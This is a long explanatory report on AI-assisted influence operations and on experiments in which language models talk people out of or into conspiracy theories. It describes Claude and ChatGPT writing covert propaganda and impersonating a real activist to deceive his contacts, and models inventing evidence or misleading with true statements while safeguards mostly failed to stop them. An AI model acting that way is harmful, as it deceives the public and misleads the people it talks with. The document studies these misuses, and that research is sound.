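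In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner had reportedly created. The operator supplied the topics and pro-Russian talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts that read like the work of a local journalist. It also drafted staff contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, scored employees' articles and recommended whom to fire. When the operator wanted to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them, Claude refused.

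In an operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copied his style and held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, they didn't realise that an AI was involved, which suggests that Claude imitated his habits well enough to pass with people who knew him. There is no record of whether the conversations changed anyone's mind.

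### Fake experts and real editors

OpenAI has reported other operations that got their work into genuine news outlets. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a Russian-origin account that wrote commentary about African politics. Many of the articles appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a University of Bergen graduate. OpenAI found his name on 53 articles but no credible evidence that he exists. A photograph said to show him matched one of a St Petersburg law student.

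Another operation defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its operators used ChatGPT to write articles and then comments praising or discussing them. They also attacked the Argentine edition of *Rolling Stone*, which had reported on Rudnev, by posting complaints under its items about music. Someone replied "eh????" to one complaint. The operators' Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, but some of their articles appeared in regional newspapers.

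In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two campaigns that probably came from China. One blamed AI data centres for Americans' rising electricity bills, and the other criticised American tariffs and technology policy. Most of the posts got little or no response. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has an interest in publicising foreign campaigns against them. It acknowledges that the data-centre campaign exploited worries Americans already had, and exploiting those worries doesn't make the people who voice them propagandists.

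The two operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, were more successful. In the Iranian one, seven fake journalists placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium outlets, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The operators used ChatGPT to polish the English and draft the emails offering the articles to editors. Darren Linvill, who studies propaganda at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped them write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. But one of the outlets was the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where users post without staff review.

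The Russian operation set up a "Social Research Center" in Latin America and controlled it through an invented woman named Mia Clark. The centre hired local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published was the local staff's own research rather than AI text. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior.

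In one of those reports, they claimed to have posed as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles associate with wartime massacres. Newspapers in Peru and Poland ran matching stories, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. The trick depended on knowing what would offend Poles, but nothing in the case suggests that the operators needed a language model to know this.

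CFR's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* describes a similar fake institute, with purported experts, research papers and its own index of national sovereignty. Its operators used AI to promote the institute in several languages without the mistakes that used to expose such campaigns. CFR concludes that AI is speeding up influence operations more than transforming them. OpenAI's October cases fit that conclusion.

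### How far the messages spread

Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. It has six categories:

1. The message stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or one community on each of several platforms.
3. It spreads through several communities on several platforms.
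4. Mainstream media repeat it.
5. Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people pass it on.
6. It leads to a policy response, violence or some other concrete action.

None of the first five operations that OpenAI exposed in 2024 scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. These are ratings from the 2026 disclosures:

| Operation | Where its material appeared | Category |
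|---|---|---|
| Kenyan posts praising a minister | Fake and local accounts on one platform | 1 |
| Chinese posts on data centres and tariffs | Fake accounts on X | 1 |
| French network of news sites | Its own sites and X accounts | 2 |
| Malaysian election platform | Its own accounts and fake news site | 2 |
| Iranian social media comments | Social media | 2 |
| Invented news for rural Bangladesh | Video channels on several platforms | 3 |
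| "Manuel Godsin" articles | African news sites | Low 4 |
| Defence of Rudnev | Argentine news sites | Low 4 |
| Iranian fake journalists | About a dozen online outlets | 4 |
| Radio operation in the Central African Republic | FM radio, Telegram and local news | 4 |
| Russian research centre in Latin America | Peruvian and Polish press | 5 |

The operations that relied on their own accounts and sites all rank lowest for reach. OpenAI sees the same pattern across its 30 cases, where operations that place material in real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. Anthropic found that most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement, and that state broadcasters gave propaganda its widest real audience.

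Broadcasters such as Radio Lengo Songo already had an audience. People in Bangui can hear the station because it has an FM transmitter, whether a person or a model wrote the script. Anthropic also banned four people who used Claude to prepare copy for Russian state outlets such as RT and Sputnik. It doesn't know how much of the outlets' output Claude helped write. One published item that matched this copy was a Telegram post with about 2,000 views, and another was broadcast.

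In OpenAI's February cases, accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network, posted batches of comments that ChatGPT had written. Some comments got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to how popular the accounts were. The comments weren't identical or randomly assigned to accounts, but a gap that large is hard to explain by differences in wording.

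The scale is a rough guide because it measures where a message went, not how many people noticed it. An article that 300 people read on a small news site can score 4, while a video that a million people watch within one community on one platform scores 1. Ratings can also rest on bad information. In 2024 OpenAI gave an operation called Stop News a 3, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) acknowledges that Viginum, the French government's counter-disinformation agency, and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional.

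Operators also exaggerate their influence. The Russians behind the research centre took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and the Malaysian platform's dashboard showed millions of views that Anthropic couldn't verify. People who sell influence, or report to a boss who pays for it, have an incentive to inflate the numbers.

### What an AI company can't see

Anthropic can see someone use Claude to write propaganda, but once it is published, the company has to rely on public posts, other companies and outside researchers to track what happens next. A social media platform sees the posts and their audience but may not know which model produced the posts.

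The cases also aren't a fair sample. Anthropic banned some operators before they could build an audience, which partly explains their low reach. Careful operators may never get caught. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and they may prefer ones that are dramatic or make their safeguards look good. The share of published operations that failed is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often AI propaganda fails.

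AI companies may not detect influence operations that use downloaded models. In one case, a ChatGPT user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. According to OpenAI, the wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and used AI models running on the operators' own computers. An AI company cannot stop someone from using a downloaded model by banning their account. OpenAI learned about this effort only because one participant also used ChatGPT for paperwork.

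### A propaganda site before and after AI

The best evidence of how AI changes the work of propagandists comes from DC Weekly, a Russian-run website that posed as a Washington news outlet. Until September 2023 it copied articles from other sites, mostly RT and The Gateway Pundit, an American far-right site. Then it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them. Outsiders know this because the operators sometimes published the model's notes by mistake, including a note that an article "favors Republicans and Trump while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light".

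Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected 22,889 DC Weekly articles from April to November 2023. After switching to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during its busier period before the switch. The researchers used that period as the baseline because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, which would have exaggerated the increase. The operators may have changed other things at the same time, such as how many people they employed, so AI may not explain the whole increase.

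The researchers also found that the articles covered a wider mix of topics. They had a program sort the text into 28 topics and estimate what share of each article belonged to each one. They then calculated the article's entropy, a measure of how mixed it is:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article on a single topic has an entropy of 0, and one split evenly between two topics has an entropy of 0.69. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, about 55%. Because the researchers averaged entropy over individual articles, the rise shows that a typical article mixed more topics, but not necessarily that the site covered more of them. A newspaper with separate articles on football, crime and farming covers several topics even if each article covers only one.

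Other results suggest that the site's subject matter did change. The site published much more about guns and crime after the switch to AI, even allowing for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. It also started taking articles from Fox News, whose less partisan copy the model could rewrite with the slant the operators wanted. Before using AI, the operators had been limited to sources that already had that slant.

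To test whether quality had suffered, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main point, with no significant difference between them. Readers also found the site equally credible. The earlier articles were copies of professionally written propaganda and commentary, so a 2023 model that is now long obsolete had matched experienced writers at a much higher volume.

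Wack and colleagues measured what the site produced and how people reacted when paid to read it, but not how many people read it on their own. Their results therefore don't show whether the site had more influence after its output more than doubled.

### Eleven things Zelenskyy didn't buy

DC Weekly's rewritten news served mostly to make the site look like a real newspaper, so that an occasional invented story would seem believable. The site belonged to the campaign that researchers now call Storm-1516, which has been linked to the false video about James Talarico. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that the campaign probably includes former employees of the "troll factory" that Yevgeny Prigozhin ran in St Petersburg. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) notes that the operation has been publicly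 attributed to Russian military intelligence.

Storm-1516 uses a method called narrative laundering. Its operators first place a story somewhere obscure, then pass it through more respectable-looking outlets and paid influencers until real people start repeating it without knowing where it came from. One story said that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery in New York and got a sales assistant fired. It ran in The Nation, a Nigerian newspaper, according to Clemson News' *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian ‘narrative laundering’*.

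*State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026) measured how much attention 11 stories got after Storm-1516 released them between July 2023 and December 2024. The stories claimed that Volodymyr Zelenskyy or his wife had bought extravagant things, including yachts, a French vineyard and a Bugatti sports car.

Usually nobody can tell how much of a conversation a propagandist is responsible for. If Russian accounts call Zelenskyy corrupt and other people do the same, the others may have thought so already. The luxury purchases get round this problem because they come with rare words. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before the Russians did, and it is difficult to discuss the story without the word "Cartier". In the interview Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Warren explains that the team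 therefore mostly needed only counts of posts, not the posts themselves. For each story and week, they calculated:

share = posts with the name and the story's keywords / all posts with the name

The name could be Zelenskyy's or his wife's, in several spellings. The researchers tracked each story from four weeks before its release to four weeks after the week it came out, which gave them 99 observations. They then estimated the average rise in each week:

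shareᵢₜ = aᵢ + bₜ + error

The term aᵢ is the usual share for story i before its release, and bₜ is how far the share rises above that level in week t. They did the same for Google searches. They also had a language model label 40,000 randomly chosen posts, to see whether general talk of Zelenskyy's corruption increased. The rises in this table are in percentage points:

| | Posts with the story's keywords | Posts implying corruption | Google searches with the keywords |
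|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| First week | +7.6 | +6.8 | +5.3 |
| Second week | +0.9 | −0.6 | +2.5 |
| Third week | +1.6 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| Fourth week | +0.3 | +2.0 | +0.4 |
| Fifth week | +0.3 | +0.7 | +0.3 |

An average story appeared in about 7.6% of all posts about Zelenskyy on X in the week after its release. The standard error implies a 95% interval of about 4% to 11%. X carried about 75,000 posts about him a day, so that share of a typical week's posts would be roughly 40,000. The French network's 8,913 articles did not produce a comparable number of posts.

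The first column is good causal evidence, because it is hard to think of another reason thousands of people would suddenly connect Zelenskyy with Cartier. Talk of corruption in general is harder to interpret, since real news about Ukraine could have broken in the same weeks. But it rose from about 10% of posts to 17%, which wouldn't have happened if the planted stories had merely replaced other accusations.

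The researchers checked the language model's labels on 299 posts by hand. Of the posts it had labelled as implying corruption, 87% did, but it had missed 42% of all the posts that implied corruption. If it missed vague insinuations more often than made-up claims about a Bugatti, the true rise was smaller than the measured one.

Bots could also have inflated the numbers. Warren and colleagues repeated the analysis without the fifth of users with the fewest followers, and the results were similar or larger. An earlier Viginum investigation of 77 Storm-1516 stories found paid influencers but no widespread use of bots. The rise in Google searches also suggests that real people saw the stories, though someone who searches for "Zelenskyy Bugatti" may be checking whether the story is false.

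Journalists debunked nearly all the stories, often quickly, but the debunkings got little attention on X. The language model counted more than 27 posts supporting the idea of a corrupt Zelenskyy for every one debunking it.

Each story's effect was brief. An extra 6.8 points in 11 weeks averages out to about one point over all 78 weeks, so the researchers estimate that the campaign raised talk of corruption by about 10% overall. They also suggest that Storm-1516 could have held 7–10% of the conversation on its chosen topics throughout the period, since it released nearly one story a week. That assumes its other stories did as well as these 11, which nobody has tested. Operators tend to repeat themes that work, so the stories about luxury purchases may have been among their more successful ones.

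The results also don't show what AI contributed. People invented the stories and paid influencers to spread them. The researchers didn't compare AI-written versions with human ones. A propagandist could have run much the same campaign without a language model, as Soviet intelligence did through newspapers.

### Whether supply or demand sets the limit

Simon, Altay and Mercier would predict the French network's failure, since they think demand limits misinformation more than supply does. In their view, the few people who read many false stories usually look for stories that suit what they already believe, and publishing another 8,913 articles doesn't create more such people. Better quality may not help much either, because an old photograph with a new caption already satisfies someone who wants to believe it. A message tailored to one voter still has to get that voter's attention, which is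 as hard for a propagandist as for a political campaign.

Storm-1516 partly fits this argument, since Linvill says that the influencers take its stories to communities that want them to be true, which means the campaign serves a demand that already exists. But people who already thought Zelenskyy was corrupt posted more accusations in total, whereas under a strict version of the argument they would have only swapped one accusation for another. A new story can evidently revive dormant interest, at least for a week.

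Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026) that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question. The evidence on DC Weekly supports her first claim. On the second, Warren and colleagues cite two studies, from 2020 and 2023, that found no change in the political attitudes or voting of Americans who had seen posts from Prigozhin's troll factory on Twitter.

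Warren and colleagues think those studies could have missed most of the effect. Suppose that 1,000 people see a Russian post, and some of them repeat the story in their own words to 100,000 others. A study that compares the 1,000 with everybody else puts the 100,000 in its comparison group. If the story shifted both groups by two points, the study would find no difference. This is a fair criticism of the method, but it shows only that the studies could have missed an effect, not that there was one.

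They also argue that propaganda can work by changing what people discuss, without changing what they believe. Earlier research found that American legislators tend to follow the topics their supporters discuss on Twitter. If a politician's feed fills with posts about Zelenskyy's yachts, the politician may conclude that voters are turning against Ukraine, even if nobody's beliefs have changed.

Congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene shared the yacht story and used it to argue that anyone who voted to fund Ukraine was funding corruption. Meduza reports that JD Vance repeated either a different Storm-1516 story or a related one, so the campaign has reached people with power. But Greene had opposed aid to Ukraine long before the story appeared, and Congress approved about $61 billion in aid in April 2024, a few months after she shared it. A week of attention could plausibly lead to a change in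 policy, but nobody has yet measured whether it does.

Language models help least with the hardest part of an influence operation, which is getting attention. They make articles easy to produce, but Storm-1516 got attention through a memorable lie and influencers who already had followers. The Iranian operation is the best counterexample. The model's command of convention, shown in fluent English and a convincing pitch, helped the operation's fake journalists reach some readers through real publications, though these were small.

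### The 2026 midterm elections

Storm-1516 is still active. Maitland and Lee (2025) report in *400 and Counting* that in 2025 covert Russian operations, with Storm-1516 in the lead, overtook official state media as the largest source of the false claims about the war that NewsGuard had recorded. NewsGuard counted claims rather than readers, so this doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding that state media reach more people.

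On 2 November 2026, the day before the American midterms, YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) reported that the operation had fabricated claims against three Democratic Senate candidates. The Talarico video shows that such a fake can attract viewers.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate yet of whether these fakes lost any candidate votes. The Clemson method could show how much of the discussion about a candidate was about the fakes, if they contained a word as distinctive as "Cartier". Their effect on votes would be much harder to measure, because a fake that reaches voters in every county leaves no unexposed group for comparison. The American government may also have dismantled much of its capacity to monitor influence operations, according to Dean Jackson, who interviewed Warren and Linvill after the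 election.

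## Conversations that weaken or strengthen belief in conspiracy theories

A conspiracy theory claims that powerful people secretly worked together and hid what they did, so believing one gives someone a new reason to distrust those people. Experiments on conspiracy theories are the most direct test of whether a model can create or reduce distrust, because researchers can randomly assign who talks to a chatbot and what it argues. They don't have this control over a planted story that spreads before an election.

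Many psychologists thought that people believe conspiracy theories to satisfy a need to feel in control, certain or special, and that evidence could therefore do little to change their minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected instead that believers had never heard a good answer to their own reasons. A committed believer often knows far more about the theory than the person arguing with them, and two believers may rely on different evidence.

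### Answering each person's own reasons

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested this idea on about 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each session went like this:

1. The participant described a theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that is now obsolete, condensed the theory into one sentence. The participant rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true.
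3. The model received the participant's explanation as the first message of a conversation, along with their rating and an instruction to talk them out of the theory.
4. After three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average, the participant rated the sentence again.

A control group talked to the model about something else, such as firefighters or whether cats are better than dogs. In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people whose theory the model challenged than in the control group. In the second, it fell by 12.3 points more. Both drops were about 20% of the starting level. In the first experiment, 27% of the people whose theory the model challenged finished below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who considered the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

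About 1% of participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments. Talking with the model did not clearly reduce their belief. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the conversations as true.

The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found that belief had not risen again. In the British political experiments, well over half of the effect had disappeared within a month. The results may differ because voters keep hearing both sides of a political issue, whereas few people regularly hear new arguments about who shot John F. Kennedy. Someone who has learned why a piece of evidence fails may also remember the reason. The experiments didn't test either explanation.

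In 2026 *Science* warned readers of errors in the paper it had published. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently, and a coding mistake had added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and still show a drop in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The point figures above predate the correction. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the results in two of their own experiments, which is stronger evidence than a reanalysis of the same data.

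### The same method in reverse

A model that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory might also be able to talk them into one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only people who rated it between 25 and 75. They randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory. If they had used believers for one task and sceptics for the other, any difference in results might have come from the people rather than the arguments.

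The instructions allowed the models to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. A fact-checking program rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

| Model | Rise when arguing for, in points | Fall when arguing against, in points | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6% |
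| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |

The models in the table were about as good at raising belief in conspiracy theories as at lowering it, unless they had to be truthful. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. The standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as a version whose safeguards the researchers had removed. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, one participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99%.

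The experiments had no control group, because in earlier studies people who chatted about something else had hardly changed their beliefs. If participants' beliefs did shift a little on their own, the table slightly overstates the effect in one direction and understates it in the other. Such a shift wouldn't affect the total gap between the two groups, which was about 25 points in each of the first two experiments.

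The average changes in belief were equal, but in the first experiment 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Arguing for a theory mostly persuaded people that it might have some truth to it, while arguing against it led a minority to give it up almost entirely.

Participants didn't seem to notice that the model promoting the theory was less honest. In the first two experiments, they rated its arguments as stronger than the debunking model's and said it gave them more new information. In the first, trust in AI also rose more among people who talked to the promoting model. Participants had chosen theories they found half plausible, so the debunking model had to disagree with them more than the promoting model did.

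### Misleading people with true statements

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. This cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by almost two thirds and left its debunking about as effective as before. It didn't argue for the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Often it began by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When it did argue for the theory, it had 64% of the standard model's effect.

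Some of that remaining effect came from paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. A model can mention that a government once ran secret experiments on its citizens without saying how that case differs from the present one. Paltering works like Grice's example of the closed petrol station, and a filter that checks sentences one at a time won't catch it.

The other models' results also suggest that lying more doesn't make a model more persuasive. When promoting conspiracy theories, Claude made false claims less than half as often as Gemini but increased belief more, though the two models also differ in other ways.

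OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which the researchers tested alongside Claude, Gemini and Grok, tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations, even though its instructions allowed it to lie. It argued against the theory in most of the others, and lowered belief by 14 points when it was supposed to raise it. A company can therefore build a capable model that resists this use. But the safeguards on three of the four leading models of early 2026 didn't prevent it, and someone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. Newer models have since replaced all four.

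### Corrections and what people would share

After the experiment, every participant whose model had promoted a theory learned that the model might have lied. A second conversation then rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The participant who had become 99% sure about the chemicals ended at 10%.

This shows that people can let go of a belief a chatbot has just given them, but not that corrections usually work this well. The second model had the full transcript and answered each false claim within minutes, and participants had just read that they had probably been deceived. Few people outside a study get any of these advantages. For ethical reasons, the researchers couldn't leave the false beliefs in place to see how long they would last.

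In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a pretend social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22. When Claude and Grok promoted the theory, each raised the proportion who would share a supporting post by only about 9 points, and chance could explain either result. People may worry about looking foolish if they share something they only half believe. Participants didn't post anything, but if real users behave the same way, false beliefs from private chats would spread less than corrections do.

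These experiments strongly support the third step of the argument, that command of communication gives influence. Most models are almost equally good at weakening and strengthening belief in conspiracy theories, so whoever writes the instructions decides whether people end up better or worse informed. But the same result weakens the idea that this influence is unstoppable, since a model arguing the other side can be about as persuasive, provided that people talk to it too. The results apply only to people who were unsure to begin with, and firm sceptics may be much harder to convince.

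### Facts, tone and the neutral machine

In *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested eight versions of the debunking conversation on 1,297 people to find out what made it work. The debunking still worked when the model announced that it was trying to change people's minds, kept its answers short, or gave information without trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the researchers told the model to persuade people without using any counterevidence.

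Talking with a language model can lower belief in a conspiracy theory more than reading a list of facts does. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each run within days of a major attack. The first involved 472 people after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and the second involved 1,042 after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A conversation about the theory lowered belief by about 7 points compared with a chat about something else, while a list of the known facts lowered it by about 1 point. The facts seem to work better when they are chosen and arranged to answer the reasons a person has given. Doing this is partly a communication skill, which helps explain why knowledge alone doesn't make someone a good debunker.

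The effect was also about half the size of the one in the 2024 experiments. Investigators had released little evidence, so you would expect a smaller effect if evidence is mainly what persuades people. In the conversations about Trump, the model relied less on evidence and more on asking questions and advising people to wait for reliable information, and this still changed some minds.

Another possible explanation is that people listen to a chatbot because they see it as a neutral machine. Two studies tested this by changing what people believed about the speaker. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. The researchers also made the model's tone more human in some conversations. Neither change made a clear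 difference.

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found that belief in conspiracy theories about COVID-19 fell by about 7 points when participants thought they were talking to an AI and about 13 when they thought it was a person. Participants also rated the supposed person as more neutral. The researchers had expected the AI label to help with these theories, which matter more to most people than theories about the Kennedy assassination.

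The real gap may be smaller. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people, about a third of the human-label group, for doubting that they were talking to a human, and people who suspect a trick may also be harder to persuade. If none of those 87 changed their minds, the whole group's average would be about 9 points, close to the figure for the AI label. Either way, neither study suggests that debunking works because people think the speaker is a machine.

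A chatbot persuades people less when it seems biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had GPT-4.1 correct economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, among 2,144 Americans. Before the conversation, some people read that ChatGPT was biased against their party and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other side. This warning reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28% (95% interval, 16% to 40%). People who were warned also wrote more and argued back more.

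A chatbot's friendly tone may do more to increase trust than to debunk false beliefs. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State study in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong.

### One false story and general distrust

Someone can give up a theory about Kennedy and still think the government lies about everything. To test for a wider effect, participants in the 2024 experiments also rated their belief in 15 other conspiracy theories. Belief in these fell by 3.1 points among people whose own theory the model had challenged, and rose by 1.6 in the control group. Two months later, the first group's belief was still 2.5 points below its starting level. When models promoted a theory in the 2026 experiments, belief in other conspiracy theories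 rose too. In both sets of experiments, belief in other theories changed much less than belief in the theory discussed.

The conversations about the attempt on Trump's life didn't clearly increase trust in the official account, perhaps because one barely existed yet. Those about Kirk's murder raised trust in the official account by 5 points compared with an unrelated chat, but didn't clearly raise it more than the list of facts did.

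Costello and colleagues later asked the same people about new attacks. After a gunman was found on Trump's property two months later, those who had had a debunking conversation were less likely to think that the truth would stay hidden from most people. But debunking theories about Kirk had no clear effect on beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church a few weeks later. It lowered general belief in conspiracies by 3.3 points after a month, with an interval of 0.1 to 6.6. A single conversation may make people slightly less suspicious in general, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that it reduces belief in the theory discussed.

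### Calling a true report fake

Fakes can also give people an excuse to dismiss the truth. A politician caught doing something embarrassing can say that the evidence is fake, and this sounds more believable the more fakes there are. In 2019 the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. The tactic is older than today's AI. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, dismissed pictures of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos".

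Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test the tactic of dismissing real scandals as false. Participants read about or watched a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read an invented statement in which the politician called the story fake. The statement either stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more or accused opponents of a smear.

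Both versions worked against written reports. In one of the experiments, 44% of people who had read about the scandal said they wouldn't support the politician, according to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*. Among those who also read the false denial, 32% to 34% said so. Even supporters of the other party were susceptible. The denial won more support than an apology or silence, but a denial that didn't mention fake news may have worked just as well. Some of the dividend may therefore come from simply denying the story, which politicians could do long before deepfakes.

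The tactic mostly failed against video, although blaming opponents helped in one experiment. But Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found a large effect in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. They showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, real footage of an American politician slurring their words, then had them read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Participants rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7 after the false claim and 3.0 after the apology.

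The two results may differ partly because the studies used different comparisons. Schiff and colleagues compared the false claim about a video with no response, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology, which confirms that the politician was drunk and may lower the rating by itself. Consistent with this, Grohmann and colleagues found that the false claim made people more inclined to think the video was fake, but that this accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in ratings. Their study still suggests that video may not protect against such false claims for long, because convincing fakes have become much easier to make since they ran it in early 2024.

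Neither study found that a false claim of fakery directly reduced trust in the media. In the German experiment, people who thought the real video was fake tended to trust the media less, but they may have distrusted it beforehand. A single statement about one scandal is also a weak test of how years of fakes might affect trust.

Some evidence suggests that the general threat of fakes can hurt accurate news. Both research teams draw on work by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick, who argued in 2020 that deepfakes may leave people uncertain even without deceiving them, and that this uncertainty could reduce trust in news. Grohmann and colleagues also cite studies in which awareness of misinformation made accurate information seem less credible. Warnings about bias can do similar harm. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning weakened corrections that reflected what most academic economists think.
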